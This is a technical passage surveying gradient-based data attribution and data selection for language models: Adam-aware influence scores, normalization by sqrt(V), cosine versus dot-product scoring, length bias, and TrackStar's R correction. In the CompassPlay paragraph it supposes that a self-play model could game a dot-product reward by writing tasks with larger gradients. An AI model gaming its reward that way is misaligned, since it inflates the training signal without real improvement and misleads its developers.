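On average, the Adam update scores 4.5 points above random choice, and the raw gradient scores 3.7 points above it. The 0.8-point difference comes mostly from BBH, and on TydiQA the raw gradient is slightly ahead. Xia and colleagues give no standard deviations for this comparison. In their main experiments with the same model, LESS's scores varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points on each benchmark. A separate test of projection lengths appears to include the same Adam configuration, run with one seed, and its average is 49.7, the same as the raw gradient's here. The Adam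 update's advantage over the raw gradient may be real, but these experiments are too noisy to establish it.

The warm-up run matters more than the optimizer's moments. Selecting data with raw gradients from the original Llama-2-7B, with no warm-up, gives an average of 46.2, barely better than random selection. Raw gradients after the full warm-up give 49.7, a gain of 3.5 points without using $m$ or $V$. Part of this gain probably comes from using four checkpoints instead of one. With a 5% warm-up and Adam updates, one checkpoint gives 47.8 and four give 49.3.

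### Effects that arrive after the step

LESS scores only the immediate effect of an update. With $\beta_1=0.9$, the current step applies a tenth of a document's gradient through the momentum term, and later steps apply the rest. Even with $V$ fixed and later gradients unchanged, it takes seven steps for half of the effect to reach the parameters. This delay can change the ranking because it doesn't scale every document's effect equally. Later steps normalize the delayed part with different values of $V$, and the shifted parameters change the gradients of later batches.

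Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, tested how well a one-step score predicts later effects. AdamW is a common variant of Adam that applies weight decay, a slight shrinking of the parameters, separately from the gradient. They compared pairs of training runs that differed in one batch's gradient and then processed identical batches. In two small image classifiers, they followed each pair for 12 steps and recorded the largest change in loss. The exact loss change after one step had rank correlations of 0.545 and 0.566 with this largest change. A linear calculation that carried the change in gradient through the parameters and both moments raised the correlations to 0.888 and 0.762.

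In simplified quadratic problems, perturbations constructed to have identical one-step effects had different effects later, and the full calculation ranked those later effects almost perfectly. On language models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the full calculation's median rank correlations were between 0.714 and 0.833, though each test had only eight candidates. The experiments concern the size of a whole batch's effect over a few steps, so they are indirect evidence about tracing single documents. However, they show that a perfect one-step score can rank later effects poorly.

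### AdamW-influence

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) follow an individual example's effect to the end of training. They want to predict what would happen if one training step left out the example and the rest of the run used the same batches in the same order.

An older method, SGD-influence, estimates the effect of leaving out a document under plain SGD. Leaving it out shifts the parameters by a multiple of the document's gradient and changes nothing else, because plain SGD keeps no running averages. Each later step multiplies the shift by $I-\eta_t H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of that step's loss. Under AdamW, leaving out the document also changes the running averages $m$ and $V$, which affect later steps, so shifting the parameters alone cannot reproduce the removal.

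Deng and colleagues therefore apply the change to the batch gradient, $g_t(\epsilon)=g_t-\epsilon\,g_m$, where $g_m$ is now the document's share of the batch gradient and $\epsilon=1$ removes it completely. They differentiate everything that follows with respect to $\epsilon$. Writing these derivatives with dots, and leaving out the bias correction and Adam's small constant, the immediate shift in the parameters is

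$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = \eta_t\left[(1-\beta_1)\frac{g_m}{\sqrt{V_t}} - (1-\beta_2)\frac{m_t\,g_t\,g_m}{V_t^{3/2}}\right]$$

The first term is the division by $\sqrt V$, and the second comes from the document's effect on $V$. At Adam's default decay rates, the ratio of the second term to the first is about $0.01\,m_t g_t/V_t$. Since $m_t$ and $g_t$ are rarely much larger than $\sqrt{V_t}$, the second term is usually about 1% of the first or less. Dividing by a fixed $\sqrt V$ therefore gives the immediate effect of one document in an ordinary batch almost exactly, up to a constant factor.

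The rest of the calculation tracks what happens afterwards. Later batches stay the same, but the shifted parameters change their gradients by an amount $h_t$, the product of $H_t$ and the current shift. This in turn changes both moments:

$$\dot m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,h_t + \beta_1\,\dot m_{t-1}, \qquad \dot V_t = 2(1-\beta_2)\,h_t\odot g_t + \beta_2\,\dot V_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Both changes then enter the next parameter update. For a model with $p$ parameters, the calculation therefore tracks $3p$ numbers instead of $p$.

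To score all examples in one pass, Deng and colleagues work backwards from the last step. They maintain a matrix that converts any change in the parameters or moments at step $t$ into a change in the final parameters. This matrix has $p$ rows and $3p$ columns, compared with $p$ columns for SGD-influence, so it takes about three times as much memory and computation per step. They approximate the Hessian with the average outer product of the examples' gradients.

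A matrix of this size is impossible for a full language model, so the method must use far fewer coordinates. TrackStar can divide by $\sqrt V$ once and then project, but AdamW-influence needs each parameter's own moments at every step. It therefore uses a random mask, as dattri-LLM does, instead of a dense projection. For language models, Deng and colleagues average the scores from ten masks to reduce noise.

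They then compared the scores with leave-one-out runs. They continued training GPT-2 on 512 blocks of Wikipedia text and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 512 instruction examples. For each model, they removed 50 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
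| GPT-2 | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer raises the correlation by roughly 75% to 100% in every row. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the division by $\sqrt V$, the momentum and the changes in $V$, so much of the improvement could come from the division alone.

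When Deng and colleagues trained the model with SGD instead, the order reversed. For a small convolutional image classifier at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, SGD-influence reached 0.808 and AdamW-influence only 0.036. They ran this check only on image classifiers, but the result is good evidence that the gains come from matching the optimizer rather than from a general advantage of the more elaborate formula.

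Even the matched method loses accuracy in longer runs. The GPT-2 correlation of 0.734 comes from a 48-step run. With four times as much text and 96 steps at the same learning rate, it drops to 0.327. Each step's linear approximation has an error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate until training ends. Pretraining takes many thousands of steps, so these experiments don't show that the method could trace the effect of a document seen early in such a run.

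### Adam-aware In-Run Data Shapley

Another approach adds up one-step scores during training, so it doesn't need to replay training or store past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A training example's Shapley value is the average change in performance from adding it to every possible subset of the other examples. An earlier in-run method, designed for SGD, computes this value separately for each training step and adds up the results.

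Adam makes this harder because each example's effect on $V$ depends on the rest of the batch. Ding and colleagues assume that every subset starts from the same stored moments, replace the changing divisor with a linear approximation, and drop the higher-order terms. If a positive score means a lower loss on the query, and we leave out the bias correction, what remains is

$$\phi_t(z_m) \approx \eta_t\,g_q\cdot\frac{\beta_1 m_{t-1}}{\sqrt{V_{t-1}}+\epsilon} + \eta_t\,g_q\cdot\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,g_m}{\sqrt{V_{t-1}}+\epsilon}$$

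The example's own effect on $V$ no longer appears in the score. The first term is the same for every example in a batch, so the ranking within a batch depends only on the second term, the one-sided division by $\sqrt V$. But the first term varies between batches, so in a total over the whole run it can raise or lower an example's score because of when the example appeared, regardless of its content.

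Because the formula is linear in $g_m$, a program can compute the scores during ordinary backpropagation without forming each example's full gradient. On GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, training processed 87.85 samples per second with scoring and 92.41 without it. A direct implementation that computed a separate Adam update for each example processed 25.58 samples per second and used two and a half times as much memory.

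Ding and colleagues' Adam-aware scores had a correlation of about 0.999 with the changes in loss from explicit one-step Adam updates, compared with 0.843 for the SGD version. Their abstract gives 0.11 for SGD scores, but that figure appears to come from comparing separate SGD and Adam training runs. In another comparison of such runs, Shapley values estimated by retraining had a correlation of only 0.058. Without a comparison between two Adam runs, it isn't clear how much of that disagreement is due to the optimizer and how much is estimation noise.

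They also tested whether they could use the scores to find a known source. They trained an 82-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, rewrote some of the training passages, and used the rewrites as queries. When the query was a light paraphrase, the original passage's average rank among about 1,000 candidates was 6.6 with the Adam version and 150.0 with the SGD version. When the query was new text on a similar topic, the average ranks were 69.4 and 233.0. BM25, the keyword method, did better than both on light paraphrases, with an average rank of 1.4, but worse than both on similar-topic text, with 328.4.

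Ding and colleagues also ran a data-pruning test, but it doesn't show whether Adam scores would be better than SGD scores for choosing data to train a model with Adam, because the optimizer and the score changed together. They removed the lowest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples and retrained a sentiment classifier. With Adam scores and Adam training, this beat random removal by 1.7, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points. With SGD scores and SGD training, the margins were larger, at 2.6, 5.2 and 3.6 points.

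### OptiSelect

*OptiSelect* separates the two choices by scoring data with one optimizer's rule and training with another's. At each pretraining step, it draws twice as many sequences as it needs, scores them, and trains on half, favoring high scores. A sequence's score increases with its agreement with the gradient of a target set drawn from five benchmarks, and decreases with its overlap with sequences already chosen for the batch. For AdamW, the score keeps $V$ fixed and drops the momentum that all candidates share, so the agreement term again uses the one-sided division by $\sqrt V$.

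With AdamW, selection lowered the benchmark loss by 0.119 for a 124-million-parameter model and by 0.104 for a 720-million-parameter model, compared with ordinary training for the same number of steps. With Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of a mixture of momentum and gradient, selection made little difference, lowering the loss by 0.018 for the smaller model and raising it by 0.004 for the larger. With D-Muon, which replaces each momentum matrix with a nearby orthogonal one, selection raised the loss slightly for the smaller model and lowered it by 0.049 for the larger.

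All these gains require extra computation, because the method processes two sequences for each one it trains on. Ordinary training outperforms the method under all five optimizers when it trains on as many tokens as the method processes. The study ran each configuration with only one random seed.

AdamW's own scoring rule worked best under AdamW, but under D-Muon, AdamW's rule and even raw gradients selected better data than D-Muon's own rule. *OptiSelect* explains such results by the spread of the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the top half of the candidates improves a step by about 0.8 standard deviations of the score, so a rule that gives every candidate nearly the same score can improve the step only slightly. With Lion, for example, momentum alone often determines the sign of the update, so swapping one sequence for another hardly changes the step.

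The rule may then be accurate about that step but useless for choosing data, because the sequence also affects later steps through the momentum. The D-Muon result does not directly test exact matching, because the experiments score data with an approximation to D-Muon's update that takes less compute.

### Why accurate scores don't always select better data

The fidelity tests require a method to rank individual examples by small changes in loss during one particular training run. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ changes the weight of every parameter in that comparison, so a mismatch with the optimizer directly lowers the correlation. LESS has the easier task of deciding whether each example belongs in the top 5%, and mistakes near the cutoff often exchange one useful example for another. Raw gradients can be good enough for this, especially since Ding and colleagues found that SGD scores had a correlation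 of 0.843 with one-step Adam effects.

LESS also scores examples using checkpoints from the warm-up run, whereas the final model starts again from the original weights and trains on the selected data, so its moments and gradients will be different. When Xia and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on data that LESS had selected using Llama-2-7B, the average score was 59.4, the same as when LESS used Mistral-7B itself. Random data gave 57.1. If replacing the entire scoring model makes so little difference, it isn't surprising that replacing the Adam update with the raw gradient makes little difference too.

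The benchmarks are also an imperfect test of the scores. The scores predict changes in loss, but Xia and colleagues found that a lower loss on the target examples didn't always mean higher accuracy.

Optimizer matching can still help selection when the scores apply to the run in progress. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, using AdamW-influence with a two-step lookahead to choose half of each batch. Perplexity on the target task, a measure of prediction error, was 1.886, compared with 2.029 for SGD-influence. When they used LoRA and kept 80% of each batch, the figures were 1.859 and 1.872, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

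Scoring errors matter more in tracing than in selection because a user may look at only the first few documents in a ranking. An error that moves the true source from rank 5 to rank 500 would hardly affect a method that selects 13,500 examples, but it would hide the source from the user.

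## Unit-normalizing gradients and the effect of document length

Dividing by $\sqrt V$ evens out differences between parameters, but one document's gradient can still be many times larger overall than another's. The dot product of two projected gradients depends on their sizes as well as their directions:

$$\phi_q\cdot\phi_m = \|\phi_q\|\,\|\phi_m\|\,\cos(\phi_q,\phi_m)$$

Here $\|\phi\|$ is the norm of a gradient, its length as a vector. The cosine depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Unit normalization divides each vector by its norm, so their dot product is just the cosine.

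Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), document A's is (6, 8) and document B's is (2, 0). The dot products with the query are 6 and 2, so A ranks first, although the larger component of its gradient is orthogonal to the query's. The cosines are 0.6 and 1, so B ranks first under cosine similarity.

LESS and TrackStar both use cosine similarity, as do *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small text encoder to imitate gradient-based rankings, and *Select or Project?* (2026), which compares ways to reduce the dimension of gradients. The two 2026 papers use it because a large norm can otherwise dominate the score, regardless of how well the directions agree.

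The norm carries information because, to first order, one SGD step on document A lowers the query's loss three times as much as a step on B. But a document with a very large gradient also changes the model's predictions on many other inputs, so it can rank near the top for queries that have little in common with each other. Poorly predicted text and a large number of tokens both make a document's gradient larger.

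In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) documented how a model's bad predictions on training examples affect influence functions. They found the most influential training image for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The results included only 2,704 different training images, so most test images shared theirs with others. The model usually got these training images wrong, giving their correct labels an average probability of just 0.168. With a normalized score, the results included 8,776 different images, with an average probability of 0.938.

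A second experiment used a network that classifies surnames by language of origin. For "Vasyukov", which the network correctly classified as Russian, influence functions returned Russian names that it had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Bakai" and "Jugai". The normalized score returned "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov".

### How the number of tokens affects the norm

A document's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens, and its norm depends on whether one averages them or adds them up. A toy model makes the difference clear. Suppose each token's gradient is the sum of two parts. One part has norm 1 and is the same for every token in the document, perhaps because it reflects the topic. The other is noise with norm 10 that points in an independent random direction for each token. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other and to the shared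 part, so the squared norms add up. For a document of $T$ tokens,

$$\|\text{average}\|^2 \approx 1+\frac{100}{T}, \qquad \|\text{sum}\|^2 \approx T^2+100\,T$$

| Tokens | Norm of the average | Norm of the sum | Cosine with the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 33 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 141 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 1,049 | 0.95 |

Averaging a document's per-token gradients cancels noise and keeps the part they share. Less noise cancels in short documents, so they have larger gradients. Summing instead makes the shared part grow in proportion to the number of tokens $T$ and the noise grow with $\sqrt T$, so long documents have larger gradients.

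The two biases also arise differently. Suppose the query's gradient has norm 1 and points along the shared part of a relevant document. With averaging, the document's expected score is 1 whatever its length, but the noise in a 10-token average is ten times as large as in a 1,000-token average. Short documents' scores therefore vary more, and many of the top few percent in a large pool are short documents that scored high by chance. With summing, the expected score increases with length, so a relevant document scores 10 if it has 10 tokens and 1,000 if it has 1,000. A 1,000-token document whose shared part has a cosine of 0.02 with the query scores 20, outranking the relevant 10-token document.

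In measurements on real models, each bias has the same direction as in the toy model. Xia and colleagues found that with LESS's averaging, longer completions have smaller gradients and smaller Adam updates. In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) checked whether this holds throughout fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on 10,000 instruction examples and saving it every 10 steps. On four datasets, the gradient norm was consistently negatively correlated with the number of answer tokens. Chang and colleagues found that with TrackStar's summing, web passages had larger gradients than single Wikipedia sentences. Without unit normalization, their method often retrieved long, irrelevant passages.

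Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *In Good GRACEs* that the norm of the averaged gradient falls roughly as $1/\log T$, which would make it three times smaller at 1,000 tokens than at 10. The toy model gives a factor of 3.2, though this close match depends on setting the noise to 10. If the tokens' gradients had nothing in common, the norm would fall as $1/\sqrt T$, a factor of 10 over the same range. The slower decline suggests that the gradients of tokens in one text have something in common.

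The toy model's weakest assumption is that the noise is independent across tokens. Xia and colleagues, who suggest a similar model, point out that the tokens of a text are related, so their noise should be too. A more realistic model would need to describe these relations, and they don't attempt one.

Xia and colleagues note that a method for selecting pretraining data, developed at about the same time as LESS, also averages over tokens, but its sequences all have the same length. Its results therefore don't show whether it would favor short texts if lengths varied.

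Unit normalization makes the choice between averaging and summing irrelevant for a plain gradient. The sum is $T$ times the average, so both point in the same direction and have the same cosine with any query. This remains true after dividing by a fixed $\sqrt V$ and projecting. It isn't exactly true of LESS's Adam update, which also contains old momentum and the example's own effect on $V$.

### Normalized and unnormalized scores in LESS

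Xia and colleagues tested the effect of normalization by replacing the cosine in LESS with a dot product. They used each score to select 5% of the pool, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each selection and compared the results with random selection.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Dot product | Cosine | Mean length, dot product | Mean length, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
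| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 19.7 | 44.4 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 19.0 | 101.2 |

Randomly selected texts had a mean length of 105.4 tokens, so the dot product strongly favored short ones. Its selections did worse than random ones on TydiQA and BBH. The average score across the three benchmarks was 45.7 for the dot product, 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for the cosine, so LESS's whole advantage over random selection depends on normalization. The 3.6-point gap between the cosine and the dot product is several times the usual variation between random seeds, and much larger than the 0.8-point gap between Adam updates and raw gradients in Xia and colleagues' comparison of optimizers.

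The cosine seems to favor text lengths that suit the task, rather than just replacing a bias toward short texts with a bias toward long ones. It selected short texts for MMLU, whose answers are single letters, longer ones for TydiQA, whose answers are short phrases, and the longest for BBH, whose answers include written-out reasoning. Xia and colleagues think that training only on short texts would keep a model from learning to write long answers, which would explain why the dot product hurt performance most on BBH.

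The cosine also did better than the dot product in a different kind of experiment, though less clearly. In *CompassPlay* (2026), a language model writes coding tasks and learns by solving them. It receives a reward for writing tasks whose gradients agree with those of a set of reference problems. If the reward is a dot product, the model can increase it by writing tasks with larger gradients, without improving their agreement in direction. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine reward gave an average accuracy of 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the dot product. But each figure comes from a single run, and on mathematics the dot product was ahead for most of the 200 steps.

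Panigrahi and colleagues correct for length without fully normalizing the gradients. They multiply each averaged gradient by $\log T$, which cancels the trend they measured but keeps other differences in size. They want to choose which model should write training text for a smaller one, and the remaining differences help because random or uninformative text produces large gradients. In attribution, the same correction would reduce the bias toward short documents, but badly predicted documents could still dominate the ranking.

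### Relative influence

Barshan and colleagues derived a normalized score by adding a constraint to influence functions. An ordinary influence function gives every document the same small extra weight $\epsilon$ and estimates how much the query's loss changes. Their version lets $\epsilon$ differ between documents but limits how much the model as a whole may change. The highest-scoring document is the one that changes the query's loss most within that limit.

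The first version limits how far the parameters may move. Extra weight $\epsilon$ on document $z_m$ moves them by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_m$. If the distance can be at most $\delta$, the largest allowed weight is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\delta}{\|H^{-1}g_m\|}$$

The weight lowers the query's loss by about $\epsilon\,g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m$, so the largest possible reduction is

$$\delta\;\frac{g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m}{\|H^{-1}g_m\|}$$

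Since $\delta$ is the same for every document, it doesn't affect the ranking. The remaining fraction is the cosine between the query's gradient and the document's parameter change $H^{-1}g_m$, multiplied by the query's norm. Barshan and colleagues use absolute values because they also want to find harmful examples, whereas a search for proponents keeps the sign.

The second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix $F$, the average outer product of gradients when the labels come from the model's own predictions. For an example with gradient $g$, the extra weight changes the loss by $-\epsilon\,g^\top F^{-1}g_m$. The average squared change over examples labeled by the model is

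$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\epsilon\,g^\top F^{-1}g_m\right)^2\right] = \epsilon^2\,g_m^\top F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]\,F^{-1}g_m = \epsilon^2\,g_m^\top F^{-1}g_m$$

The last step uses $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]=F$. Limiting this average to $\delta^2$ and solving for $\epsilon$ as before gives the score

$$\frac{g_q^\top F^{-1}g_m}{\sqrt{g_m^\top F^{-1}g_m}}$$

Barshan and colleagues call this $\ell$-relative influence. Applying half of the correction to each gradient, so that $\phi=F^{-1/2}g$, shows that it is also a cosine. The numerator becomes $\phi_q\cdot\phi_m$ and the denominator $\|\phi_m\|$, so the score equals $\|\phi_q\|\cos(\phi_q,\phi_m)$.

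TrackStar also applies half of its curvature correction to the query gradient and half to the document gradient before normalizing, and Chang and colleagues justify this by citing $\ell$-relative influence. The equivalence is only as accurate as their approximation to $F^{-1}$. LESS corresponds to the first version, because it compares the query's raw gradient with the document's Adam update. If every update is rescaled to move the parameters by the same distance, the predicted drop in the query's loss is proportional to LESS's cosine.

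Barshan and colleagues tested how much the constraint reduces actual influence. For each of 100 test images of digits, they removed the highest-ranked training image and retrained a logistic regression model. Removing the image chosen by ordinary influence changed the test image's loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0086 for $\ell$-relative influence. The standard errors are 0.0023 and 0.0028, so the difference may not be real. However, removing the image chosen by $\ell$-relative influence moved the parameters only about a tenth as far, and the overall change in the training losses was about a thirteenth as large. Removing the nearest neighbor by pixel distance changed the test loss by 0.0048.

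According to the derivation, unit normalization should select more specific documents but slightly reduce their influence on the query. However, Chang and colleagues found that it also increased the tail-patch score on their 8-billion-parameter model, even though that score measures the effect on the query and not side effects. They find this somewhat surprising and conclude that normalization removes noise from the influence scores.

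This explanation is plausible. The random error of a projected dot product grows with the norms of both gradients, so a document with a very large gradient can get a high score by chance. In a corpus of millions of documents, such documents can fill the top of the ranking. The optimizer may also contribute. A step on a single document could easily exceed the threshold above which Adafactor shrinks updates. If so, a larger gradient would not cause a correspondingly larger step, and the gradient's direction would matter more than its size.

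### What the cosine can't measure

Cosine similarity doesn't measure how much a document changed the model's output. Two documents with a cosine of 0.3 can have effects that differ by a factor of 100 if their gradient norms differ by that much. For example, if a training run averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, a long document contributes more to the update than a short one. Xia and colleagues therefore see the preference for short texts as a sign that one should ideally select tokens rather than whole texts, not as a failure of the first-order formula.

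The same problem affects documents that the model already predicts almost perfectly. Their gradients are tiny, but normalization scales them up to the same size as any other. This can help if the model learned the document early in training and the gradient has shrunk since then, but it can also hurt, because the remaining gradient may be unrelated to what the model learned from the document. TRAK deals with such documents by multiplying their scores by $1-p_i$. Multiplying the whole gradient by this factor before normalization has no effect, because normalization cancels it.

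Large gradients may also help someone find errors in the training data. Barshan and colleagues say that they designed their method to hide mislabeled and unusual examples, and that a data scientist who suspects a faulty dataset may want to look at the rankings both with and without normalization.

Cosines also don't add up over groups of documents. With unnormalized gradients, the sum of the documents' scores equals the score of their combined gradient:

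$$\sum_m \phi_q\cdot\phi_m = \phi_q\cdot\sum_m\phi_m$$

Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0) and two documents have gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 0). Their dot products with the query's gradient sum to 9, which correctly predicts that a step on both documents will help. Their cosines are 1 and −1, which sum to 0. The difference matters whenever scores are added across documents, as in the linear datamodeling score, which sums the scores of all the examples in a subset, or in estimating how much one website contributed to an answer. Even the unnormalized sum is only an approximation, because it implies that two copies of a document help twice as much as one, which Xia and colleagues point out is unlikely.

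Cosines don't sum over parts of the model either, because each layer's gradient has its own norm. *Select or Project?* therefore stores a separate dot product for each component, from which it can compute the exact cosine for any set of components. Similarly, storing each document's norm with its normalized gradient makes it possible to recover the original dot product. For the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched, the norms would add only about 1.5 gigabytes to the index.

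### Relevant sentences in long documents

Normalization doesn't help a long document that has only one relevant sentence. In the toy model, suppose 20 tokens of a 1,000-token document have a shared part in the query's direction, and the other 980 have a shared part at right angles to it. The summed gradient has a component of 20 along the query and a norm of about 1,030, so its cosine with the query is 0.02. If the 20-token sentence were a separate document, its gradient would have a norm of 49 and a cosine of 0.41.

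Compare these with a 1,000-token document that is loosely related to the query throughout, so that its shared part has a cosine of 0.05 with the query:

| Document | Dot product of summed gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant sentence alone, 20 tokens | 20 | 0.41 |
| Same sentence in a 1,000-token document | 20 | 0.02 |
| Loosely related document, 1,000 tokens | 50 | 0.05 |

The dot product ranks the loosely related document first. Cosine similarity puts the short relevant document first, but still ranks the loosely related document above the long one that contains the relevant sentence.

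Chang and colleagues saw this kind of error in TrackStar's results even with normalization. For the prompt "Présent is in the following language:", their model wrongly answered "English". One of the top three proponents for that answer was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" many times, followed by lists of languages that usually included English. The researchers suspect that the many weak matches in such passages add up. Normalization removes the advantage of exact repetition, since ten copies of the same gradient point in the same direction as one. But a page that only repeats one passage still scores as high as a single copy would, because it has no unrelated text to lower its cosine. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens would address the problem more directly.

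The cosine itself can also depend on document length. In the toy model, a relevant document's cosine with the query rises from 0.30 at 10 tokens to 0.95 at 1,000, because a longer text averages out more of the noise. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) proved a similar result for averages of a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token. If all the vectors share a common direction, the expected cosine between two averages rises with the length of either text, even if the texts are unrelated. Mitra and Kumar confirmed their formula for the expected cosine with random vectors. In four models trained on code, the ratio of the texts' lengths explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how similar Python appeared to other programming languages.

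Mitra and Kumar didn't study gradients, so the size of the effect for gradients is unknown, but the same algebra applies. If the documents' gradients share a direction that the query's gradient also has, long documents will have higher cosine similarity to the query whether or not they are relevant. Normalization can't remove this effect because it changes only a gradient's size, not its direction.

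### Normalizing the query

For a single query, only the documents' normalization affects the ranking. Dividing the query's gradient by its norm divides every document's score by the same number, so their order doesn't change. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) gives the scores in both cases for text embeddings used in search. Normalizing only the query gives $\|\phi_m\|\cos(\phi_q,\phi_m)$, so documents with larger norms keep their advantage. Normalizing only the document gives $\|\phi_q\|\cos(\phi_q,\phi_m)$, which ranks documents the same way as the cosine.

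The norm of a query's gradient can change how documents rank when one combines scores from several queries. Suppose query 1 has a gradient of norm 10 and query 2 has one of norm 1, and the documents' gradients already have unit length. Document A has cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with the two queries, and document B has cosines of 0.1 and 0.9. Without normalizing the queries, A's total is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 and B's is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so A ranks first because of its weak match with the larger query. With normalization, the totals are 0.4 and 1.0, and B ranks first. The ranking changes in the same way if one takes the highest score instead of the total, as LESS does to combine the subtasks of a benchmark. Without normalization, a subtask with large gradients could determine most of the selection.

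LESS also sums scores from four checkpoints, and the query's gradient norm can differ between them. With dot products, checkpoints where the query has a larger gradient would count for more, so the query's norm could change the ranking even for a single query. With cosines, only the learning rate determines how much each checkpoint counts.

Within a subtask, LESS averages the target examples' gradients and then normalizes the average, so an example with a large gradient still has more influence on the average's direction. Normalizing each example's gradient before averaging would give them all equal weight.

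## Down-weighting gradient directions that examples share

Even after division by $\sqrt V$ and unit normalization, two gradients can be similar for reasons unrelated to the queried fact. Many of Chang and colleagues' queries follow fixed templates, such as "Thompson River is located in the following country:". A query's loss counts only the completion, but the template still affects the gradient through the layers' inputs. At the final colon, where the model predicts the country, these inputs are probably similar for every river or town. The queries' gradients then share a component, and a passage with similar wording can match it without mentioning the river. Chang and colleagues found that passages that mostly just resembled the template repeatedly appeared as proponents.

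The template's effect is spread over many parameters, so dividing each parameter's gradient separately can't isolate it. The autocorrelation matrix $R$ measures how large the gradients are along any direction, meaning any fixed combination of their entries, so it can be used to isolate the effect.

### How the correction by R works

Chang and colleagues compute $R$ as in TRAK, except that they divide the gradients by $\sqrt V$ before projecting them. With $\phi_i$ for the short vector of example $i$, and $u$ for any direction of length 1,

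$$R=\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad u^\top R\,u=\sum_i (u\cdot\phi_i)^2$$

The second formula gives the total squared size of the examples' gradients along $u$. A singular value decomposition of $R$ finds perpendicular directions $u_k$ and the total $s_k$ for each. The correction divides a gradient's component along each direction by the square root of that total:

$$R^{-1/2}\phi=\sum_k \frac{u_k\cdot\phi}{\sqrt{s_k}}\,u_k$$

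Chang and colleagues multiply both the query and document gradients by $R^{-1/2}$, so the score is a dot product of two vectors transformed the same way, with the full $R^{-1}$ between the original gradients. They normalize each vector to unit length only after this step, so the large shared components have already been shrunk when the norm is computed.

Since $R$ uses gradients before unit normalization, examples with large gradients affect it most. A passage whose gradient norm is ten times another's contributes a hundred times as much to $R$. The directions that count as common in $R$ therefore come mostly from long or badly predicted passages.

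A full $R$ for vectors of 65,536 numbers would have 4.3 billion entries. Chang and colleagues instead pool the model's layers into 16 blocks and compute a separate matrix for each. Eight blocks cover the attention weights of four consecutive layers each, and eight cover the other weight matrices of the same layers. Each block has 4,096 dimensions, so the 16 matrices have 268 million entries in total, and decomposing them takes about 1/256 of the computation. But the correction ignores relations between blocks. If a template affects attention weights in early layers and other weights in late ones, each block's matrix can shrink only that block's part of the pattern.

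### What R adds to the division by V

Both corrections divide gradients by their typical size, $V$ for each parameter and $R$ for combinations of projected entries, so they overlap. If parameters' gradients were uncorrelated, dividing by $\sqrt V$ would give the gradients the same typical size in every direction. $R$ would then be close to a multiple of the identity matrix and would barely change the ranking.

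Correlated parameters need $R$. Suppose two parameters have an average squared gradient of 1, and the average product of their gradients is 0.9. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ changes nothing. Ignoring projection and using averages instead of sums,

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The average squared gradient is 1.9 along the direction in which both parameters increase together and 0.1 along the direction in which one increases as the other decreases. Two examples that both have gradient $(1,1)$ have a raw dot product of 2, and so do two that both have gradient $(1,-1)$. After the correction, the first pair scores about 1.05 and the second scores 20, because gradients are usually much smaller along the second pair's direction.

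Chang and colleagues found in ablations that using $V$ and this ordinary $R$ together worked about as well as using either alone. Changing the examples used to compute $R$ produced a larger improvement in retrieving documents that state the fact.

### Mixing training and query gradients

An $R$ computed from the training corpus, $R_{\text{train}}$, shrinks directions that are common in ordinary text. But a template that appears in thousands of queries may be rare in the corpus, in which case $R_{\text{train}}$ won't shrink its direction and may even amplify it. TrackStar therefore adds a second matrix, computed from the gradients of the queries themselves:

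$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

$R_{\text{eval}}$ is large along directions that many queries share, such as those of the template. But its values are tiny along directions that the queries hardly use, so using it alone amplifies any small components a query has there, because they are divided by the square roots of those values.

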